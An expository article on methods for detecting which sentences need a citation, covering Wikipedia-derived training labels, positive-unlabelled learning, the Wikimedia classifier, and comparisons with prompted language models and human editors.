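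*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, which it defines as claims that describe a single event or state and include the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it in the real world. This definition includes "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" but excludes advice, opinions and events in a story.

They applied the method to answers that GPT-4 wrote for different kinds of prompts and counted the verifiable claims per sentence:

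| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.03 |
| Conversations that users shared online | 0.92 |
| Simple explanations for lay readers | 1.71 |
| Answers about history | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

The stories averaged about 34 sentences, so a typical story contained one verifiable claim, while a typical sentence in a biography contained two.

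Song and colleagues also had three people check 320 extracted claims against up to ten Google search results each. The results supported 176 of the claims (55 percent) and contradicted 9 (2.8 percent). For the other 135, the results were inconclusive, usually because they left some part of the claim unsettled. In seven cases they both supported and contradicted the claim. Some claims were too vague to look up, such as one about an unnamed systematic review of nicotine research.

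VeriScore combines contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, "unsupported". In this sample, 94 percent of the unsupported claims were inconclusive, so reading the "unsupported" share as an error rate would greatly overstate how many claims the search results contradicted.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Microsoft's Claimify, which handles meaning more carefully and uses a language model in three stages. It first drops sentences with nothing checkable and trims opinions from the rest. It then looks for ambiguity and discards a sentence if readers of the surrounding text would probably disagree about its meaning. Finally, it splits what remains into claims that make sense by themselves, with any added context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]."

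The context kept in a claim can determine which source a program finds. For example, a program might shorten a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies to "Miller has been described as an architect". A page about a building designer named John Miller supports the shortened claim, which is even true, but the page has nothing to do with the original sentence.

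Metropolitansky and Larson found that Claimify did better than the existing methods they tested, though on criteria they had proposed themselves. Their annotation work also shows that people need practice to recognize a checkable sentence. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from Microsoft's chatbot. Their agreement rose from 0.44 in a practice round to 0.72 in the final one, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

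Claimify keeps every checkable claim, however trivial, but some later methods add a filter. In *MedFact* (2025), a dataset for checking medical answers in Chinese, a language model extracts the claims and then judges them by a newsroom's criteria: popularity, public interest, impact and timeliness. But a patient who asks about a rare drug interaction may need a source for a claim that is neither popular nor timely.

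*WildClaims* (2025), a study of real conversations with chatbots, comes closer to citation need. It counts a factual claim as check-worthy if verifying it through external sources seems necessary. "Water is wet" and "Cows drink water" don't meet this standard, and would likewise be exempt on Wikipedia as common knowledge. However, the standard has no counterpart to Wikipedia's rules on quotations or living people, and it relies on annotators' judgment rather than a community's written policy.

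### What a source-need detector adds to fact-checking

The most obvious advantage of a citation-need classifier is speed, because it processes each sentence once and doesn't search for evidence. Song and colleagues report that GPT-4 took 35 minutes per 100 claims to prepare them one at a time using SAFE's method. Newer models are faster, but a fact checker still has to search for evidence and read it.

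A classifier can flag a sentence as needing a source even when there is no evidence to find. A careful fact checker would have to answer "not enough info" for the lichen figure, which a user might mistake for a failed search.

Citation need also concerns what a writer owes readers, even when a claim is true. A fact checker may confirm the sentence about Joe Hipp, but a reader who sees it without a source still has to trust the writer. The same applies when a chatbot gives a correct answer without a source.

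The flag doesn't show whether a sentence's source is any good. Researchers remove footnotes before the classifier processes a sentence, so the classifier's output is the same whether the footnote leads to the *Great Falls Tribune*, to a page that never mentions Hipp, or nowhere. A tool that lists sentences that need a source but have no footnote would drop the Hipp sentence as soon as someone added any link.

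A sentence that a classifier doesn't flag as needing a source can still be false. One of FEVER's examples is "Fiji's largest island is Kauai", which is false because Kauai is in Hawaii. A classifier could fail to flag it because it is worded like the plain geographical facts that editors often leave without a source.

Petroni and colleagues suggest using a classifier to find the claims that need a source and SIDE to propose one. This would help with true claims such as the one about Hipp. But it could also add a footnote to the Dewey sentence citing the *Chicago Daily Tribune*, because neither program looks for evidence against a claim.

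## How editors' citations and tags become training labels

Redi and colleagues needed tens of thousands of sentences labelled as needing or not needing a source. This was too many for a few dozen volunteer editors to label, and the researchers did not think the task suited crowdworkers. So they used decisions that editors had already made while writing articles. They gave a sentence the label 1 (needs a source) if an editor had added a footnote to it or tagged it "citation needed".

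The label 0 is harder to assign. An editor who decides that a sentence needs no source normally just leaves it alone, and so does an editor who never thought about it. Redi and colleagues took their 0s from paragraphs that had no footnotes at all, and built three datasets:

| Dataset | Articles | Sentences labelled 1 | Sentences labelled 0 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Featured | 5,260 featured articles | Have a footnote | No footnote anywhere in the paragraph | 10,000 of each |
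| Tagged | 26,140 articles with at least one citation-needed tag | Have the tag | No footnote anywhere in the paragraph | 10,000 of each |
| Random | Articles of any quality | Have a footnote | No footnote anywhere in the paragraph | 50,000 of each |

(The original paper misprints the size of the random set as "20,0000". The figure of 50,000 comes from Wright and Augenstein, who reused the data.)

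The featured set shows what editors do when they source an article carefully. The tagged set is closer to how a classifier would be used, because its positives are unsourced sentences that at least one editor wanted sourced. But its negatives come from the same poorly sourced articles, where a paragraph with no citation may need one and just not have been tagged yet.

The choice of dataset changes what a program can learn. Lead sections and missing footnotes are strongly linked only in the featured set, where the correlation was −0.62. It was −0.07 in the random set and too weak to make the top five in the tagged set. Redi and colleagues suggest that editors of featured articles follow the rules for writing leads, while a "citation needed" tag can appear in a lead as easily as anywhere else.

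### What a missing footnote can mean

A footnote shows that somebody found a source. A sentence may lack a footnote for several unrelated reasons: it states common knowledge or retells a plot, a footnote two sentences later covers it, its writer relied on a book that the article lists only at the end, or nobody has examined it critically since it was written. A program that collects sentences can't tell these cases apart.

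Editors often disagree with the label 0, even for featured articles. When Redi and colleagues hid the footnotes and asked editors which sentences needed a source, the editors had an F1 of 0.98 on sentences that had one but only 0.61 on sentences that didn't, because they asked for sources that the articles did not have.

Redi and colleagues count this as over-labelling by the volunteer editors. They note that many people, often with knowledge of the subject, decide on the footnotes of a featured article over a long time, while the volunteers made quick decisions about an unfamiliar article and probably fell back on the general policy. That is plausible, but some of those sentences may have needed a source. The comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations because it counts a missing footnote as the correct label.

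### Three rules for the label 0

Later researchers kept the basic idea but changed the negative rule, the rule for labelling a sentence as needing no citation. The difficult case is a sentence that has no footnote but shares a paragraph with one that does. Redi and colleagues leave such sentences out of the data. Quaremba and colleagues label them 1 (needs a citation), because they noticed that a neighbouring footnote often covers them. Baigutanova and colleagues label them 0 (needs no citation), as they do every sentence in a featured article without its own footnote.

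Quaremba and colleagues discuss two passages from the German Wikipedia that show the effect. The article on the album *Useless* has a footnote for a Bochum label's vinyl release of the album in 2004, but none for another label's release on pink vinyl in 2017. In the article on the city of Augsburg, the section on rivers and lakes has six paragraphs and only one footnote, in the last paragraph.

| Sentence | Redi and colleagues | Quaremba and colleagues | Baigutanova and colleagues |
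|---|---|---|---|
| The 2004 vinyl edition (footnote) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 2017 pink edition (no footnote, same paragraph) | Left out | 1 | 0 |
| Any sentence in the first five Augsburg paragraphs (no footnote) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Quaremba and colleagues think the footnote in the *Useless* passage clearly covers both editions, so they consider 1 the correct label for the pink one. The Augsburg footnote appears to cover all six paragraphs, and every rule gives the wrong label there. Applying footnotes to earlier paragraphs as well would fix this case but mislabel others, because a footnote at the end of a section often covers only its own paragraph.

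The two 2026 papers make it possible to see how much the rule matters. For English, German and Russian, both groups drew only on featured articles, and they ended up with similar numbers of sentences. The share that they labelled 0 is very different:

| Language | Labelled 0 by Baigutanova and colleagues | Labelled 0 by Quaremba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 511,614 of 1,193,975 (43%) | 20,824 of 1,162,860 (2%) |
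| German | 685,580 of 885,118 (77%) | 273,180 of 888,937 (31%) |
| Russian | 418,045 of 690,021 (61%) | 26,195 of 735,450 (4%) |

Most of the gap must come from sentences that share a paragraph with a footnote attached to another sentence. Some of it has other causes. For example, Quaremba and colleagues drop lead sections, where footnotes are rare. Both groups call the result citation need, but two in five English sentences "need no source" under one rule and one in fifty under the other.

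Each rule has a drawback. Under the stricter one, a sentence in an English featured article can get a 0 only if its paragraph has no footnotes. Few paragraphs lack them, and those that do are not typical of the articles. Many are probably plot summaries, like the one for the film *Aliens* from which Quaremba and colleagues take an example. The English 0s also differ from the 1s in topic more than in most of the other languages, and they contain numbers far less often than the 1s do. A program could therefore do well partly by learning to recognize fiction. In German, where the rule leaves many more 0s, the 0s and 1s are much more alike. For example, 33 percent of the 0s and 35 percent of the 1s contain numbers. The classifiers are also much less accurate in German, at about 66 percent, than in English, at 90 percent.

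The looser rule yields many more 0s from ordinary paragraphs, but it teaches the program where editors put footnotes as well as which claims need them. If an editor writes three sentences from one book and puts the footnote after the third, the first two get a 0 and the third gets a 1, whatever they contain. Baigutanova and colleagues also give their program the sentences before and after, and leave a blank where there is none. A blank after a sentence shows that it is the last in its paragraph, where a footnote covering several sentences usually goes.

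German articles are a hard case under any of these rules because their editors often list the literature at the end without tying it to particular sentences. Baigutanova and colleagues found this when they looked at German articles by hand. The median German featured article has footnotes on 23 percent of its sentences, compared with between 40 and 57 percent in the other nine languages they studied. Readers can still check the claims against the listed literature, but a program trained on these articles is given many historical and scientific claims labelled as needing no source.

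Checking the data by hand may not reveal this problem. Quaremba and colleagues inspected 540 of their sentences, 30 per language, and found that between 90 and 100 percent had the correct label, with German at 100 percent. But they checked whether the software had applied the rule correctly, not whether each sentence needed a source, so a sentence from the Augsburg section would pass. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that editors' habits depart from the rule.

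All three groups also balance their training data, with as many 0s as 1s, so a classifier's output can differ from the actual probability that a sentence in a real article has the label 1. Suppose that a program trained on balanced data gives a sentence a probability of 0.5, meaning that its wording and context favour neither label. If the sentence comes from an English featured article, its chance of having the label 1 is the share of sentences there that have it, which is 98 percent under the stricter rule and 57 percent under the looser one.

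### Treating sentences without a footnote as unknown

Quaremba and colleagues suggest that future datasets could use soft labels, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Wright and Augenstein had already done something similar in 2020. They treat a sentence with a footnote as one that needs a source, and a sentence without a footnote as unlabelled. This is positive-unlabelled learning, which trains on known positives and unlabelled examples. They took the method from a 2008 paper by Charles Elkan and Keith Noto and added a step.

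The method distinguishes two facts about a sentence. Let s = 1 if it has a footnote, which anyone can see, and y = 1 if it needs a source, which nobody has recorded. The method then makes two assumptions:

- Every sentence with a footnote needs one, so s = 1 implies y = 1.
- The sentences with footnotes are a random sample of all the sentences that need a source. In other words, each sentence that needs a source has the same chance, c, of having received one.

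The researchers first train an ordinary classifier to predict p, the probability that a sentence has a footnote. Under the two assumptions, a sentence has a footnote only if it needs a source and an editor has supplied one. If q is the probability that a sentence needs a source, and c is the probability that an editor has supplied one when it does, then p = c × q, so q = p/c.

To estimate c, they run the classifier on footnoted sentences they kept out of its training and average its outputs. These sentences certainly need a source, so q is 1 and p should equal c.

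They can then calculate w, the probability that a sentence *without* a footnote needs a source. The probability that a sentence needs a source and lacks one is q − p, or p/c − p. Dividing by the probability that it has no footnote, 1 − p, gives

w = (p/c − p) / (1 − p) = ((1 − c)/c) × (p/(1 − p))

Suppose that c = 0.8 and that the classifier gives a sentence p = 0.6. Then

w = (0.2/0.8) × (0.6/0.4) = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

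The same result follows from counting. Out of 100 sentences like this one, 60 have a footnote. Editors supply footnotes for 80 percent of the sentences that need them, so 75 of the 100 must need one. That leaves 15 that need a source among the 40 without a footnote, and 15/40 is 0.375. (If p is larger than c, the formula gives a number above 1, which can't be a probability, so in practice somebody has to cap it.)

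Wright and Augenstein then train a second classifier. Its training data includes each sentence with a footnote once, as a positive, and each sentence without one twice, as a positive with weight w and as a negative with weight 1 − w. The sentence in the example would have weight 0.375 as a positive and 0.625 as a negative.

Their own addition is to relabel the clearest cases. They estimate the share of all sentences that need a source by adding up the sentences with footnotes and the weights of the rest:

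share = (number with footnotes + sum of all w) / total number

Suppose 500 sentences have footnotes and 500 don't, and the weights of those without average 0.3. The estimated share of positives is then (500 + 150)/1,000, or 65 percent. The method ranks the sentences without footnotes by w and turns the top 150 into full positives, which brings positives to 65 percent of the data. The other 350 still go in twice with their weights. Their positive weight raises the share of positives slightly above the estimate, which should make the classifier more likely to label a sentence positive.

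For Wikipedia, they trained on the featured set and tested on the tagged set. "Spread" is the standard deviation over 15 training runs that differed only in their random starting point:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Spread of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redi and colleagues' network, run again | 75.3 | 70.9 | 73.0 | – |
| BERT, a language model from Google, with ordinary labels | 78.8 | 83.7 | 81.0 | 1.5 |
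| BERT with weights | 78.8 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 1.0 |
| BERT with weights and relabelling | 78.4 | 85.6 | 81.8 | 1.0 |

Almost all of the improvement came from using a better language model. Weighting and relabelling together added 0.8 points, which is less than the typical difference between two runs of the same program. That gain is in recall, as expected when the training data has more positives. Wright and Augenstein take it as confirmation that Wikipedia's labels are better seen as positive and unlabelled, but it is only weak evidence for that view.

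The test set has the same defect as the training data, which makes the gain harder to judge. The sentences labeled 0 are ones that nobody tagged, in articles with known gaps. If a classifier flags a sentence that an editor overlooked, that counts as a mistake. A method designed to find overlooked positives therefore loses precision on this test for some of its correct predictions.

The formula also doesn't specify whether y means that a sentence makes a checkable assertion or that it needs a source on Wikipedia. "Paris is the capital of France" is checkable but needs no source there. Wright and Augenstein define the positive class as sentences that make a checkable assertion about the world, and note that Wikipedia's citation rules don't capture all of these. Two experts used this definition to relabel the 100 Wikipedia sentences that the classifiers ranked highest, and their labels matched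 the original ones with an average F1 of 85.

### Whether the sentences with footnotes are a random sample

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that every sentence that needs a source is equally likely to have received one. Wright and Augenstein defend this assumption by saying that each annotator marks only the cases that seem clear, and that many annotators' choices combined come close to a random sample. That doesn't follow, because if every annotator marks the clearest cases, the combined labels will mostly be clear cases too, unless annotators have very different ideas of what is clear.

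The evidence about Wikipedia's editors also goes against the assumption. Andrea Forte's group interviewed people who add many citations, compared references in featured articles with those in others, and read 35 random articles. According to a summary of their 2018 paper, *Information Fortification*, on the academic wiki AcaWiki, editors often described citing as a defensive act that keeps material visible. They cite in response to controversy, which may arise naturally or through a process such as article review. A fact that specialists have long taken for granted may still need a footnote to stay on Wikipedia, where a wider public may question it.

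Footnotes should therefore be most common on claims that somebody might challenge. A dull, obscure claim, such as the opening date of a minor canal, needs a source just as much under the policy, but its author has less reason to defend it. This also applies to featured articles, because they are reviewed as part of becoming featured, and review is one of the things that prompts editors to cite.

Chen and Roth (2012), in *The dynamics of referencing in Wikipedia*, followed a sample of relatively mature articles and found that editors add references in periods of heavy editing, once an article has reached a certain length and number of revisions. The people who add them tend to be the article's main contributors. A claim that an occasional editor adds in a quiet period is therefore presumably less likely to get a footnote than the same claim from a regular contributor during a major rewrite.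 This should distort the random set more than the featured set, since featured articles have been through such rewrites. The study is 14 years old, and editors' habits may have changed.

An invented example shows what goes wrong when c is not the same for all sentences. Suppose that 100 contentious claims and 100 dull ones all need a source, and that editors have supplied one for 90 of the contentious claims and 40 of the dull ones. A classifier that can tell the two kinds apart by their wording gives p = 0.9 to the contentious claims and 0.4 to the dull ones. Its average output on the 130 sentences with footnotes is

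c = (90 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.4) / 130 ≈ 0.746

For a dull claim without a footnote, the formula then gives

w = (0.254/0.746) × (0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.23

The right answer is 1, because every one of these claims needs a source. The formula gives about 3 for the contentious claims, which a cap would reduce to 1. So the method finds the 10 contentious claims editors missed, but treats the 60 dull ones as mostly not needing a source. It estimates that about 24 sentences without footnotes need one, but the true number is 70.

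Positive-unlabelled learning can therefore correct for footnotes that are missing by accident, but it still tends to miss the kinds of claims that editors collectively overlook. It may still be better than labelling every sentence without a footnote as 0, which gives these dull claims a weight of 0 instead of 0.23. But w is not a reliable probability that a particular sentence needs a source.

### Correcting the labels by hand

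Quaremba and colleagues tested their labels more directly. They collected about 100 sentences from random Wikipedia articles in each of six languages, half labelled 1 and half 0, and used them to score a classifier they had trained on featured articles. Then they checked all 600 labels by hand, corrected the errors, and scored the same classifier again. In English, its measured accuracy rose from 62.6 to 86.9 percent.

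The accuracy and F1 figures that they report are enough to work out what happened to the 99 English sentences:

| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that need a source | 49 | 85 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 44 | 74 |
| Sentences that need none | 50 | 14 |
| Of these, flagged by the classifier | 32 | 2 |

The classifier had raised 32 false alarms under the original labels but only 2 under the corrected ones, so at least 30 of the 32 flagged sentences did need a source. This is the clearest evidence that a missing footnote in an ordinary article is a poor sign that a sentence needs no source. Of the sentences that the rule had labelled as needing no source, roughly seven in ten did need one.

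The new accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that flagged every sentence would have scored 85.9 percent on the corrected labels. The classifier did better than that program on the 14 remaining negatives, correctly leaving 12 unflagged. But 14 sentences is a very small sample, and the corrected labels are the researchers' own judgment.

Accuracy improved less in the other languages. In Italian, it rose from 61 to 70 percent, and the counts imply that the classifier caught 60 of the 89 sentences that needed a source. In Ukrainian, it rose only from 71.4 to 72.4 percent, and the classifier caught 67 of 92. Quaremba and colleagues also report a fall in Norwegian, from 70 to 68 percent, but this is probably an error, because they give an F1 of 0.93 for the same sentences, which is possible only if the accuracy was at least 86 percent.

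They conclude that classifiers trained on featured articles generalize well to ordinary ones. The English result supports this, but the Italian and Ukrainian results support it only partly. The experiment is more informative about evaluation. Anyone who tests a citation-need classifier on ordinary articles with uncorrected labels will badly underestimate its precision, and may prefer a worse classifier that copies the editors' omissions.

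### Machine-written text

All of these methods assume that a person decided where the footnotes go. That was a safe assumption when Redi and colleagues published in 2019, but it has become less safe since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that about 5 percent of 3,000 English Wikipedia articles created in August 2024 were made with AI. Editors who clean up chatbot-written text report finding invented references and real ones unrelated to the subject.

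When a chatbot writes the footnotes, the labels taken from them no longer record an editor's judgment. A label can still be correct when the reference is invented, since a sentence about a medieval battle needs a source whether or not the cited book exists. But a chatbot puts footnotes where its training, which included Wikipedia, makes them likely, so a classifier trained on its text is partly learning an imitation of the editors. If the chatbot attaches a footnote to every sentence, the classifier will learn that every sentence needs one.

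The English Wikipedia's editors have responded with increasingly strict rules. In August 2025 they adopted a policy that lets anyone nominate a suspected machine-written article for speedy deletion, which skips the usual week of discussion. In March 2026 they banned using language models to write or rewrite article content. Since September 2026, the site's editing software has also warned people who paste in text containing the hidden traces that major chatbots leave.

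These rules should help keep future labels human-made, but they depend on somebody noticing violations, and a careful user can remove the obvious signs. They also allow editors to use language models to copyedit their own prose and to translate articles from other editions. A translation can keep the original's citation style, so an English article translated from German may have a bibliography at the end and few footnotes in the text. A program would then label its sentences as needing no source, as if an English editor had decided this, when the missing footnotes only reflect German practice.

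The March 2026 prohibition applies only to the English edition. Smaller editions have fewer editors to catch machine-written text, and researchers also have the fewest labelled sentences from them.

Featured articles are probably the safest source for now, because reviewers read them closely and many are older than ChatGPT. Baigutanova and colleagues took theirs from a copy of Wikipedia made in May 2024, before either rule existed. Researchers could be stricter and use only footnotes added before late 2022, since Wikipedia's edit histories record who added each one and when. They would lose newer topics, but they could also use the histories to see which footnotes followed a tag or a dispute, which none of these datasets records.

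## What the classifiers learn and how accurate they are

In 2019, Redi and colleagues trained a classifier that later researchers have used as a baseline. It is a recurrent neural network, which processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running numerical summary of the words so far.

### How the 2019 network reads a sentence

The network first replaces each word with a list of 100 numbers. These come from GloVe, a ready-made table in which words that people use in similar ways have similar numbers. The network then goes through the words in order, and after each one it updates its summary, which is also a list of numbers:

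new summary = (1 − z) × old summary + z × candidate

The candidate mixes the new word with the old summary, and z, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the candidate goes into the new summary. The network computes both using weights it adjusts in training. If one number in the old summary is 0.2, the candidate for it is 0.9, and z is 0.75, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.725. If z were close to 0, the word would leave the summary almost unchanged.

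The simplest version of the network classifies a sentence using only the summary after the last word. In a long sentence, that summary can lose information about an important early word. Redi and colleagues therefore added attention, which uses the summaries from all the words. The network reads the sentence in both directions, so the summary at each word reflects what comes before and after it. It then takes a weighted sum of the summaries, with weights that add up to 1.

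Take the invented sentence "Fans claimed it worked". If one number in the four summaries is 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, and the weights are 0.15, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.20, the sum is

0.15 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.4 = 0.655

Most of this comes from "claimed".

A separate network turns the section's title into another list of numbers. The program joins the two lists, and a final layer converts them into the probability that the sentence needs a source. Attention improved the results by 3 to 5 percent. With or without it, the network did far better than two conventional classifiers. One counted certain verbs and parts of speech, and the other averaged the numbers for all the words.

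### Verbs, numbers and the lead section

Redi and colleagues correlated the labels with the words on their verb lists to find out which features go with a footnote. In featured articles, "say" and "underline" had the highest correlations, at 0.107, followed by "realize" and "suggest" at 0.068. Among sentences that editors had tagged, "believe", "disagree" and "claim" were also in the top five. Most of these verbs report what somebody said or thought, and a reader may well want to know where they said it.

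The correlations are tiny, partly because any one verb is rare. Even if every sentence with "underline" had a footnote, the word would not help classify the great majority of sentences, which don't contain it.

Position in the lead section is a much stronger cue, with a correlation of −0.62 in featured articles. Redi and colleagues don't report how accurate a classifier would be using this cue alone, but we can calculate it from the correlation. Half of the sentences are labelled 0 and half are labelled 1, so a rule that labelled every lead sentence 0 and every other sentence 1 would be right between 78 and 81 percent of the time. The correlation also implies that more than half of the sentences labelled 0 came from leads. The full network is right about 90 percent of the time, so learning from the words added roughly ten percentage points to the accuracy possible from position alone.

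The attention weights give some idea of which words matter to the network. In an example labelled as opinion, "claimed" had the highest weight. In one labelled controversial, about Queen Victoria's seclusion, "eroded" had a high weight, and in scientific sentences, terms from the field did. For statistics, the highest weights were on verbs that often introduce numbers rather than on the numbers themselves.

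These patterns are intuitive, as Redi and colleagues say, but they come from a handful of sentences. A heavy weight on a word such as "claimed" also doesn't show that the word alone determined the classification, because the summary at that word includes information about the words around it.

Numbers probably influence classifiers, because they are much more common in the English sentences that Quaremba and colleagues label as needing a source. The verb lists could not show this influence.

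### Why the network beat human editors

On featured articles, the network had an average F1 of 0.904, while individual editors who judged sentences from the same set of articles averaged 0.766. Redi and colleagues conclude that the network does better than individual editors "under some conditions", but those conditions heavily favour the network.

The paper breaks the scores down by type of sentence:

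| | Sentences with no citation | Sentences with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual editors | 0.608 | 0.978 |
| Network | 0.902 | 0.905 |

The editors' figures, which the paper calls F1 scores, make more sense as the share of each type of sentence that the editors got right. An F1 score of 0.978 for sentences with a citation would mean very few mistakes, and the score for sentences without one could then be as low as 0.608 only if more than nine in ten of the sentences had a citation. If the figures are shares, editors asked for a source for 98 percent of the sentences that had one and 39 percent of those that had none.

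The network had also trained on 10,000 sentences labelled in the same way as the test sentences, by whether they had a footnote in the finished article. Redi and colleagues split their data by sentence, so some test sentences may have come from the same articles as training sentences.

Hiding the footnotes also put the editors at a disadvantage, because they couldn't tell whether a source appeared elsewhere in the article. Asking for one was therefore the cautious choice. The network didn't need this information because it had learned that lead sentences rarely have a footnote. A rule that checked only whether a sentence was in the lead would have matched the editors' average.

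The comparison shows that the network can reproduce the citation habits of featured articles better than one editor working quickly, but not that it is better at identifying when a reader needs a source.

### The system that Wikimedia runs

The Wikimedia Foundation has since put a newer classifier into production. Baigutanova and colleagues built it on a "distilled" version of multilingual BERT, a smaller model trained to imitate the full one. Multilingual BERT learned mainly from Wikipedia by filling in missing words, and unlike the 2019 network, it processes all the words of a sentence together. In general use, this kind of distillation makes the model 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster while keeping 97 percent of its ability.

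The 100,000 training sentences come in equal numbers from the English, French, German, Spanish and Russian editions. The 30,000 test sentences also cover Japanese, Portuguese, Chinese, Italian and Persian.

For each sentence, the program receives the language, the section title, the sentence and its two neighbours. This context raised the AUC by 0.111 over the sentence alone, from about 0.65 to 0.765. Including the whole paragraph helped less, perhaps because the program processes at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and cuts off the rest.

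Some of the gain from context must come from making a sentence's meaning clearer, as it would for an editor, since a sentence such as "He called it a mistake" means little alone. But the neighbouring sentences also show where a paragraph ends, which is where footnotes tend to go. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because both make footnote predictions more accurate.

Speed limited the choice of model. Wikipedia gets about six edits a second, Wikimedia wanted an answer within half a second, and its servers had to do without graphics processors, the chips that usually run such models. Baigutanova and colleagues therefore compared accuracy with the average time per sentence:

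| Version | AUC | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, a larger model from Meta, with long inputs | 0.777 | 0.101 |
| Distilled BERT | 0.765 | 0.045 |
| Distilled BERT, compressed with ONNX | 0.765 | 0.014 |
| Distilled BERT, compressed with PyTorch (deployed) | 0.750 | 0.023 |

Compression here mostly means storing the model's weights as less precise numbers. The ONNX version was faster and more accurate than the deployed version, but Wikimedia's servers were set up for PyTorch, another software package, and switching would have meant rewriting part of the system. Wikipedia's classifier could therefore be somewhat better without new research.

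At its normal threshold, the deployed version has a precision of 0.655, a recall of 0.743 and an accuracy of 0.676 on data with equal numbers of examples from both classes.

### How the same network scored 0.90 and then 0.49

Baigutanova and colleagues also ran the 2019 network on the English part of their test. It had an AUC of 0.650 and an F1 of 0.49, compared with the 0.90 reported in its original paper.

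Some of that gap comes from how the scores are calculated. The 0.90 averages the F1 scores for sentences with and without a citation, while the 0.49 covers only sentences with one. Based on the reported precision (0.647) and recall (0.395), the F1 for sentences without a citation is 0.66, so the average comparable to 0.90 is about 0.57.

Baigutanova and colleagues don't explain the rest. One likely cause is the 2026 test's looser rule for negatives, which allows a sentence labelled 0 to come from the middle of a heavily cited paragraph and look just like its neighbours. This should produce more false alarms, and the old network did flag about 22 percent of the 0s in the new test, compared with about 10 percent in its original test.

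But the negative rule can't explain most of the drop in F1. Both tests take their 1s from sentences with a footnote in English featured articles. The network caught about nine in ten of these in 2019 but four in ten in the later test. If it had still caught nine in ten, its F1 could not have fallen below about 0.62, even if it had wrongly flagged every 0. Something else must have changed too. The articles may be different, or the old program may have received the text or the section titles in a form it hadn't been trained on.

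Multilingual BERT gives clearer evidence that the rule matters, because both 2026 studies used its full-sized version. With the looser rule of Baigutanova and colleagues, it was 70.2 percent accurate across their ten languages. With the stricter rule of Quaremba and colleagues, it was 88.7 percent accurate in English. English is an extreme case, though, and accuracy with the stricter rule averaged 76.4 percent over the five languages that appear in both papers. The groups also trained the model differently. Still, a reported accuracy of 90 percent depends as much on the test set as on the program.

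This also affects the comparison between the old and new systems, because only the new one had trained on labels made by the rule that the test used. The new system is surely better, since it takes the neighbouring sentences as input and starts from a stronger language model, but the difference between 0.650 and 0.750 doesn't measure how much better. The 0.750 also covers ten languages, while the 0.650 covers only English.

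### Small trained models and large prompted ones

A large language model can do the task without any training for it. The user describes the task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and asks for a yes or no. Quaremba and colleagues compared this approach with smaller models that they trained on 5,000 labelled sentences in each language. The tests had 500 sentences per language, half with each label, and left out lead sections. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the prompt that worked best on average for each large model:

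| Model | Method | English | Average of 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Trained | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Multilingual BERT | Trained | 88.7 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted with four examples | 82.0 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted with four examples | 80.6 | 62.9 |

The trained models scored highest in nearly every language. One exception was Bulgarian, where Gemini came first with 63 percent. Both large models scored about three points lower on average with a longer prompt that listed most of the taxonomy's reasons for and against citing than with a short instruction and the same number of examples.

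Accuracy and F1 together show what kind of mistakes the models made. In English, GPT-5.2 flagged about 95 percent of the sentences labelled as needing a source, compared with about 92 percent for the trained Llama. But it also flagged 31 percent of the sentences labelled as not needing one, compared with about 13 percent for Llama. In Norwegian, GPT-5.2 flagged about 92 percent of all the sentences, so it was barely more accurate than random guessing.

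The human editors in the 2019 test made the same kind of mistake. Both they and GPT-5.2 were applying a general idea of what needs a source, with little exposure to where featured articles leave one out. Some of GPT-5.2's false alarms may be sentences that do need a source. Nearly all of the trained Llama's false alarms in the hand-corrected English sample were, but Quaremba and colleagues didn't score the prompted models on that sample. The trained models' eight-point lead in English therefore comes partly from having learned the labelling convention.

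Baigutanova and colleagues found a similar gap with older models. They prompted Mistral-7B and three versions of Llama 3 without examples, and the best reached an AUC of 0.619. They chose models that Wikimedia might one day be able to run itself, which ruled out the strongest ones. The largest version still took more than five seconds per sentence, over 200 times as long as the deployed classifier.

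Neither group tested a model released in 2026. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash date from 2025, and stronger models have replaced them, so these results don't show that prompted models in general are worse at the task. A newer model might follow the written policy more closely and still score lower on this test, because the labels reflect what editors did, not what the policy says. It might also learn the editors' convention if given a few dozen examples instead of four. For now, low running cost is a stronger argument for small trained models than accuracy, since Wikimedia can run one on ordinary processors for every edit.

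### When most flags are right and when most are wrong

All these tests used equal numbers of sentences with each label. Real text is rarely split so evenly, and the split affects how often a flag is correct.

The deployed classifier's recall of 0.743 means that it flags 74 percent of the sentences that need a source. Its precision of 0.655 on balanced data implies that it also flags 39 percent of those that don't. If both rates stay the same, the results for 100 sentences depend on how many of them need a source:

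| | 85 need a source | 10 need a source |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 63 | 7 |
| False alarms | 6 | 35 |
| Missed | 22 | 3 |
| Correctly left alone | 9 | 55 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 17% |

The first column resembles the ordinary English articles whose labels Quaremba and colleagues corrected by hand. The classifier's flags there are almost always right, but flagging every sentence would be right 85 percent of the time. The absence of a flag is misleading, because 22 of the 31 sentences the classifier doesn't flag need a source.

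The second column could describe an editor checking a featured article for missing citations, where perhaps one in ten uncited sentences needs a source. The editor would have to read 42 flagged sentences, instead of all 100, to find 7 that need one. But someone who tagged every flagged sentence without reading it would be wrong five times out of six.

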